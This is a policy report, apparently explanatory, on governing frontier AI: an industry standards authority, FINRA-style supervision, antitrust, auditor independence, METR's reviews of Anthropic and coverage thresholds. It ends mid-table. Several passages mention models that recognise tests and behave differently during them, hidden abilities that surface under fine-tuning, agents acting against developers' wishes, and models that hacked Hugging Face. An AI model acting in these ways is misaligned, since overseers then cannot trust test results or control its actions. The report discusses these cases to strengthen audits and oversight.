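These tasks address weaknesses in the present system. For example, companies' safety promises would be easier to compare if the authority set common definitions for their terms. But the authority may set auditors' qualifications too late for the first audits, because the September accord requires each signatory to hire an external auditor by 31 December, possibly before the authority exists.

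The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want others to join it. If the authority and CAISI tested the same model under different conditions, they might reach different verdicts. The group had not settled how to divide the work, who could join or which companies would have to take part. Stan adds that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. These details date from a few days before the September accord, so the plan may have changed.

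The possible leaders include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who led President Biden's science office; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). They had not yet formally approached some of the other candidates. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

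A rule that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer would exclude much of the available expertise. Christiano's two positions illustrate this difficulty, which the European standards committees also face.

The Frontier Model Forum is an older industry body, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing, and early on its members and some philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to a fund for safety research, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The new authority's founders want it to go further by setting standards that companies carry out and perhaps running tests itself. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that creating such bodies does not necessarily solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes do so to answer public worries.

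The authority would probably have better access to expertise than any government office. Its founders employ many of the people who build and test the most capable models, and they know which tests have become too easy for their own models. But the authority would have much less power. The developer in the example could ignore the result if it had never joined, and if it were a member, it might leave instead of delaying its release. Outside pressure might come from customers or insurers who insist on the authority's approval, or from a government that refuses to buy models without it.

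### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses people who sell securities and watches for market manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, funded by members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Thomas calls this a supervised self-regulatory organisation. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

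The system has four important features:

1. Membership is compulsory. A brokerage firm that dislikes the rules can't simply leave and carry on trading with the public.
2. The industry pays, so the organisation can hire experts without waiting for Congress to provide money.
3. The SEC must approve the rules, which then bind members with the force of law. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them.
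4. A member that contests a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm. Under that rule, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation would probably not qualify as a public governor of an equivalent body for AI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for AI in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google had suggested something similar in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing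 a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. It has unmatched experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

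The industry's current plan is inspired by FINRA but lacks most of these features. The table compares CAISI's present role, the planned authority and a FINRA-style body for AI.

| | CAISI | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Probably its member companies | The industry, through compulsory charges |
| Who has the expertise | Government staff | The leading developers and people they recruit | The body's own staff, with help from developers |
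| Who can compel | Nobody under the voluntary framework, though other federal powers can stop a release | Nobody yet | The body and its supervisor |
| Who can see the rules | Few outsiders, since the framework is unpublished | Undecided | Everyone |
| Who hears appeals | No dedicated body | Undecided | The supervisor, then a federal court |

In the example, a FINRA-style body could order the developer to hold back its model. The developer could challenge the testers' work before the body, then before the supervising agency, and finally in court. That is fairer than informal negotiation with the White House, but it may be slow. Even if a company wins its appeal after six months, a competitor may have released a better model in the meantime. An AI body would therefore need a fast procedure for disputes about test results, perhaps with an independent laboratory that could repeat the test within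 a week.

### Keeping the rules current

A supervised industry body might be much faster than the European standards bodies, since technical staff could draft a rule and one agency could approve it. But it might have little reason to hurry because, as Thomas points out, once the industry has written rules that satisfy the law, the easiest thing for it to do is stop writing them.

Thomas proposes an AI supervisor with powers drawn from two existing systems. The federal energy regulator can order the organisation responsible for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a given subject, but it can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can change FINRA's rules directly. The AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response is poor.

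If the cyber test became too easy for the best models, the supervisor could give the body 90 days to produce a harder one. The companies would probably meet the deadline, because they would rather write the new test themselves than leave it to officials. The supervisor would still have to approve the new test, so no private organisation could change a developer's duties on its own. This would resolve the legal difficulty with tests that change after a standard takes effect.

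The US Constitution also makes government approval necessary. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation's rules cannot bind people without it. But a supervisor that can rewrite the rules could use this power for political ends. Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could intervene, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. These safeguards make interference harder, but each also gives companies another chance to delay new tests they dislike.

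Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary agency the same advantages by letting it pay high salaries, collect money from the industry and write rules quickly. Thomas replies that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator but has repeatedly given such powers to self-regulatory organisations. He uses $1 million a year as a rough benchmark for the pay of a good AI engineer, which is far above what Congress allows most officials. His argument is about what Congress is likely to pass, not about which arrangement would be best if Congress were willing to try anything.

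### The "cartel" charge

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who leads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails. He wrote that the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

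Gomez's company, Cohere, had the lowest score of the twelve companies in SaferAI's comparison of safety frameworks, so it might have to do more than its rivals to meet a strict common standard. Zuckerberg and Huang also have businesses that new rules might restrict. But a self-interested objection can still be correct, and the danger this one describes is plausible.

Leading firms can disadvantage rivals with rules that sound neutral. For example, a standard might require developers to withdraw every copy of a model within 24 hours of finding a serious danger, which is possible for closed models but not for open-weight ones. Such a rule might be a reasonable response to a real risk or a way to remove cheap competitors from the market. Its wording would be the same in either case, so people would have to examine the evidence of danger and ask whether a less restrictive rule would work.

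The planned authority could be suspected of favoring its founders. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards may apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They could then face rules that three competitors wrote without them. The authority would also set the criteria for deciding which models need assessment. Its founders could gain an advantage by setting the threshold just low enough to include a rival's model, or high enough to exempt one of their own smaller models.

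Supporters can answer that a voluntary authority has no power to keep anyone out of the market. Cohere can release any model without Google's permission, and a cartel that can't punish outsiders or its own members is weak. This reply is fair at present, but it would be less convincing if the authority succeeded. If government departments, banks and hospitals bought only approved models, a company without approval would lose many of its customers and have no regulator like the SEC to appeal to.

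A second reply is that the members are also rivals. Thomas expects developers to want one another's practices scrutinised, because each finds different rules expensive. For instance, Google might support a strict rule on biological data that costs it little, while OpenAI might argue for one on internal use. This rivalry gives the public some protection, but it protects companies outside the group less, because members that disagree about most rules may still agree on one that burdens only a non-member.

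Thomas would have the supervisor set the coverage threshold, since existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. He would also have member companies elect the industry's governors together instead of giving each company its own seat, and he would include startups that develop frontier models. These safeguards seem better than asking the largest companies to behave fairly, but they require legislation, which the industry's current plan was designed to work without.

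### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

AI companies' legal risk under these laws depends on what they agree to do. If they adopt the same cyber test and publish their scores, the risk is probably small, because each company remains free to release its model and customers have better information. If they promise not to release any model that scores above 62 per cent unless they add extra safeguards, they restrict their products, but only narrowly and to address a particular danger. If they all agree to release nothing new until March, customers lose any improvements they would have had before then, whether or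 not the delayed models were dangerous.

According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), Hassabis's body would be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Of the three examples, this is closest to the agreement to wait until March. Such coordination could lead to a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that in September, plaintiffs accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The heads of all four had publicly supported a slowdown that month, but the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that their heads held the same opinion.

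A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this as a justification for suppressing competition. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition.

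The Chamber, a business lobby group, asked experts from across the political spectrum whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

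Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats. That would leave the planned authority's position mostly unchanged, because the exemption would cover sharing a warning about a new kind of cyberattack but not agreeing on a pass mark.

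Guidance is probably enough for common tests, but an agreement to slow down needs a firmer legal basis. If a public authority approved a limit on releases and made it binding, companies would be obeying a law instead of relying on a private promise to one another. Thomas proposes that Congress include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law that creates the supervised body. He suggests that, until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect participants from antitrust liability. That could happen quickly, but it would give the president considerable influence over the terms.

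### Paying for tests without controlling them

Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the money for testing, because testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Nguyen and colleagues compare this funding arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which undermined trust in the ratings.

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits some arrangements better than others. Agencies had a reason to be generous because bond issuers could take their business elsewhere, whereas a brokerage firm can't switch from FINRA to a more lenient regulator. Compulsory fees to a single body therefore remove one cause of the conflict, but voluntary contributions do not. If three companies each provided $50 million a year to a testing body, any of them could respond to a bad result by threatening to withdraw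 a third of the body's budget.

Thomas would collect the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No developer could then cut the budget on its own. A charge of 0.1 per cent on $150 billion of computing would raise the same $150 million. The funding would not be fully separate from developers, since Google both develops models and sells computing power, but the law would keep Google's contribution within set limits.

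Even when funding is secure, the industry can gain influence through the board. On FINRA's 22-member board, the ten industry governors need only two public governors for a majority. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that conflicts of interest among the public members can gradually shift a board's priorities towards the industry. An independent governor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company might start to sympathise with its complaints about testing.

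Thomas proposes that each new independent governor need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, so that both sides have confidence in them. This would keep out people the industry considers incompetent, but it would also let the industry veto the people who are supposed to restrain it. If all 12 independent governors supported a tough critic of the companies but only 5 of the 10 industry governors did, the critic would not get a seat. FINRA-style supervision may need a stricter standard of independence than Thomas proposes.

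The body would also have to decide what to measure. Google's plan focuses on severe dangers from frontier models, and Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this helps Google define which harms count. A body that tested only for cyberattacks and biological weapons could approve a model that leaked private data or discriminated against job applicants. Leaving those problems to other regulators might be reasonable, but people outside the industry should have a say in that decision.

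Nguyen and colleagues would separate the work into three parts. A group with no industry funding would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, which would make results from different testers comparable. Research institutions and public-interest groups would carry out the tests. Companies would have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include models they use only internally.

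Under this division, the companies would pay for the most expensive equipment without paying the people who choose the pass mark, which is an advantage over relying on the composition of a single board. At Thomas's benchmark salary, a 30-person team to write the specifications would cost about $30 million a year, which a government or a group of foundations could afford. But nobody has tested frontier models this way at the necessary scale, and the proposal includes no power to compel a developer to accept the result. This arrangement could supply the tests for a FINRA-style regulator, whose supervising agency would be responsible for making the pass mark binding. The organisations would then need to agree who must act, and by when, if the cyber test stopped working the month before a major release.

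## How compliance is checked

A pass mark does not protect people if developers can misreport their scores. Suppose the cyber test allows a model to break into at most 62 per cent of the practice networks, and a developer reports 60 per cent when its model broke into 64. Whether anyone notices depends on who ran the test, who chose the testers, and how much access the testers had to the company.

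### Four grades of conformity assessment

| Who checks | What the check can detect | What it is likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, by declaration | Errors its own staff look for | Lies, and errors its staff all make | Little beyond the test itself |
| An auditor the developer hires | Honest errors, and claims without evidence | Anything outside the agreed scope, and findings the auditor is afraid to report | The auditor's fee, plus staff time |
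| An auditor someone else assigns | The same errors, with less reason to soften the report | Records the developer hides | The same, plus an office to assign and pay auditors |
| A government inspector | Hidden records too, if the law lets inspectors demand documents | Technical problems that officials lack the skill to recognise | Public salaries, and delays if inspectors are scarce |

A declaration would not expose the developer that reported 60. An auditor hired by the developer could rerun the test and find 320 successful break-ins out of 500. But dismissing a dozen of them as doubtful would bring the score just under the limit, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to do so.

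Governments rarely do all the checking themselves because it costs too much. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that taking back the work it delegates to manufacturers would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A cheaper option is to combine different kinds of checks. American car regulators, for example, accept manufacturers' declarations of compliance and then buy a few cars to test.

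### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

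About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a system in which the researchers assigned auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the same chimneys, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences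 between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. But a regulator could copy all four, and an AI auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has much the same incentive as auditors in Gujarat had under the old system.

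Repeat measurements would be harder to copy for AI models. In Gujarat, both teams measured a known substance with accepted instruments, but two honest teams testing an AI model can get different scores if one is better at elicitation. A disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone lied. Repeat tests would work best where a computer records the result of every task, as on the practice networks.

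Repeat tests would catch frequent cheating more easily than a single false result. If an auditor falsifies 20 of 100 results and a second team repeats ten of the tests at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 90 per cent. If the auditor falsifies only one, the chance is 10 per cent. A regulator should therefore always repeat the tests that decide whether a model passes, and randomly choose which others to repeat.

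Random assignment is harder for AI audits than for factory emissions audits. There are far fewer AI auditors to choose from, and their work can expose valuable trade secrets, which measuring a chimney's emissions does not. An auditor who learns how one developer trains its models might work for a rival the following month. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could pass on such knowledge unintentionally.

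### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen was one of the carmakers that used defeat devices. Software in its diesel cars detected a laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, some cars produced up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed, but official laboratories could follow their procedure perfectly and still miss this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the high emissions in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

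An AI developer could cheat by giving auditors a safer model than the one its customers use. Auditors can guard against this by comparing the hashes of the two models, if they can also inspect the developer's servers. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A model that has learned to recognise tests and behave differently during them, without anyone intending it, is harder to deal with because even an honest developer could then report a false result. Auditors could check for this by examining samples of real use, but they would need access to customers' conversations or the company's internal records, with strong protection for privacy.

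Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating checks to a company's own employees. The FAA let certain Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, act on its behalf when certifying the aircraft. New software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

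In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the respondents, Boeing employees who checked its aircraft for the government, perceived potential undue pressure. Even well-trained people are in a difficult position when they check a product for the government while answering to a manager with a deadline. The September accord's internal safety teams will be in a similar position. The Boeing case also shows that officials can approve a product based on a description that is no longer accurate. AI developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so auditors need to know about every important change made after their tests.

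### The frontier auditing proposal

A January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues would deal with late changes by making audit findings expire. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when one of them stopped being true. Under such a rule, making MCAS more powerful would have cancelled the earlier assessment. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

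The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, because testing only the model would miss problems such as a badly protected server from which a thief could copy the model.

Besides reading records and interviewing staff, the auditors would need to see how the company trains its models and uses its computing power, and to have access to the models' internals. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator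 examine everything inside the model and retrain it. If a model did suspiciously badly on the practice networks, an evaluator with white-box access could train it on a few solved examples to see whether a hidden ability appeared.

Developers worry that such access would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some auditors read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

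Because audits differ in depth, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table lists the main differences between them and what a reader could reasonably conclude from a good result at each.

| Level | How the auditors work | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system | The system has the reported properties, if the company's information is correct |
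| AAL-2 | They see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The company's practices broadly match its claims, but it could still have hidden something |
| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine company systems and processes more fully | Hiding a serious problem would have been difficult |
| AAL-4 | They check enough for themselves to rule out deception on any important matter | The company did not seriously mislead the auditors |

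At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the false score of 60 from a summary the developer supplied. An AAL-2 auditor would probably ask for the record of all 500 attempts, but only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the developer had forged it.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and consider the two higher levels infeasible for now. Audits therefore can't yet rule out deception by a determined company. Until they can, a common regime will also need heavy penalties for lying and protection for employees who report it.

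The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that inspects accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of its writers work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal would also put those organisations under much closer supervision.

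### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has come closest to this kind of audit. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

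METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

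The review also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company put the effect of AI on its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

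The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the evidence is too uncertain to prove the public sentence false, but that sentence could easily leave readers thinking that the company was well below 2. No model test would have revealed this, because the problem was a discrepancy between a public claim and a private document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

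Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might help other developers do so. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A regulator or second auditor with access to the full version could check the conclusion without publishing the redacted information.

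Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI act against their developers' wishes. None of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in sample size and wording. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access a few months later. This is encouraging, but Anthropic could have refused, and a less confident company might have.

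### How many evaluators there are, and who pays them

There is no reliable count of people who could evaluate AI models well. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). But some signatories don't evaluate models for a living, and other capable evaluators may not have signed.

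METR's review gives a rough idea of how many auditors a common regime would need. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work, to cover one risk at one company. Reviewing five risks twice a year at each of the 12 companies with published safety frameworks would mean 120 such reviews a year, which would require about 63 full-time people. That number seems achievable, but auditors would also have to test new releases, investigate accidents and repeat some of one another's work. The reviews would cost about $63 million a year at Thomas's benchmark salary of $1 million, excluding computing.

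Computing is expensive too. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as the ones it was investigating. It takes no money from frontier developers, though Anthropic has also given it free use of models. Free credits are less of a conflict of interest than a fee, but they leave the company with some control over how much an investigator can do. A common fund could pay for the credits instead.

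Other evaluators work under contract to the companies they check. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". Fear of losing access doesn't stop every evaluator from criticizing developers, as METR's criticism of Anthropic shows.

Personal ties are also common in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, could add capacity, but they would need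 experience testing for dangerous abilities.

More evaluators won't help much if companies restrict what they can see. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access", and in November the company announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". But Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. An approved list is a serious limitation because the employee who knows about a problem may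 not be on it.

### California's attempt to "trust but verify"

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on developers' own statements. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Lawfare.

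*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's basic approach. The state trusts companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify what companies say. This lets California gather evidence before it sets detailed rules that may turn out to be wrong. But the study concludes that the state must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

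Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical and warns that without strong outside verification, California may enforce the law only in egregious cases. In that case, the developer in the cyber example would avoid enforcement unless an employee came forward or the model caused obvious harm. Both positions favor more verification. They differ mainly on whether a law without it is a good first step or a poor model for the whole country.

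In September, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets rules for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive). The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations, a year after the September accord's deadline for hiring auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators.

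California may struggle to find experts without ties to the industry. Of the contributors to the Carnegie study, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state's Office of Emergency Services. These moves bring knowledge to places that need it, but they also show why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods.

### What should follow a failure

Finding violations does little to raise compliance if no penalty follows. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second Gujarat experiment, in which Duflo and her colleagues helped the regulator roughly double inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found more violations, but most were too small for the regulator to punish.

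Publishing the failure is the mildest consequence, and should follow nearly every confirmed failure unless the details are dangerous. It lets customers and insurers react, and it would have been a fitting remedy for Anthropic's sentence about the factor of 2. If a safeguard fails, the developer should repair it by a deadline and an auditor should repeat the test.

If a model exceeds a limit on dangerous abilities, its developer should not release it until the developer has added protection or won an appeal. Delay can be a much stronger incentive than a fine. If a new model would earn $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost the developer $600 million in revenue, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel cars.

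Withdrawal is appropriate when a danger appears after release. It is the most damaging remedy for the developer and for customers who depend on the product, so the evidence should be strong or the possible harm very large. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that grounding the 737 MAX would cost it $18.6 billion, more than 70 times the $243.6 million criminal penalty it later agreed to pay. Withdrawal hardly works for an open-weight model, so the checks before release have to be stricter.

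Fines are best kept for false statements, missing reports and refusals to let auditors in. The fine for hiding a failure should be much higher than the cost of admitting one. Better access and repeat tests help auditors catch more false reports, which reduces the fine needed. If honestly reporting a failed test leads to a delay costing $100 million, the fine for lying has to exceed $1 billion when auditors catch one false report in ten, but only $200 million when they catch half.

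## Which developers and models are covered

Taken literally, "all AI developers" would include a student who trains a tiny chatbot on a laptop and a hospital that trains a model to find fractures in X-rays. Neither model could help anyone attack a network, and testing them for that ability would waste the time of scarce evaluators. No serious proposal goes that far. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, explains that legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It adds that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous and require another law.

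The EU's lowest threshold excludes many research models. Officials raised it after a public consultation because several models below the new figure were non-commercial research projects, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### Three ways to draw the line

A *coverage threshold* is the level above which a rule applies. Legislators can base it on the amount of computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, or the model's capabilities.

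Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each training token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, so the model would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models and no duties under SB 53.

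Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same training data, less than half the EU's upper threshold.

The main attraction of a computation threshold is that developers can calculate whether they will reach it before they start training. Reaching one also takes substantial resources. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a developer would need about a month to reach 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach 10^26. The European Commission acknowledges that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but considers it the best criterion available because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

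A threshold based on revenue or spending shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A Michigan bill described by CSIS, for example, would cover developers whose computing costs exceed $5 million for one model and $100 million for models over 12 months.

A capability threshold most directly addresses what people are worried about. A law could cover any model that breaks into more than 30 per cent of the practice networks in a cyber test, however small or cheap the model is, but somebody would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied.

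### The current rules

The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws all use a computation threshold to decide which models are covered, and the states add a revenue threshold for their stricter duties. Anthropic's June proposal, as reported by Quartz, combines computation with financial criteria. In the table, the EU's duties come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, New York's from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

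| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
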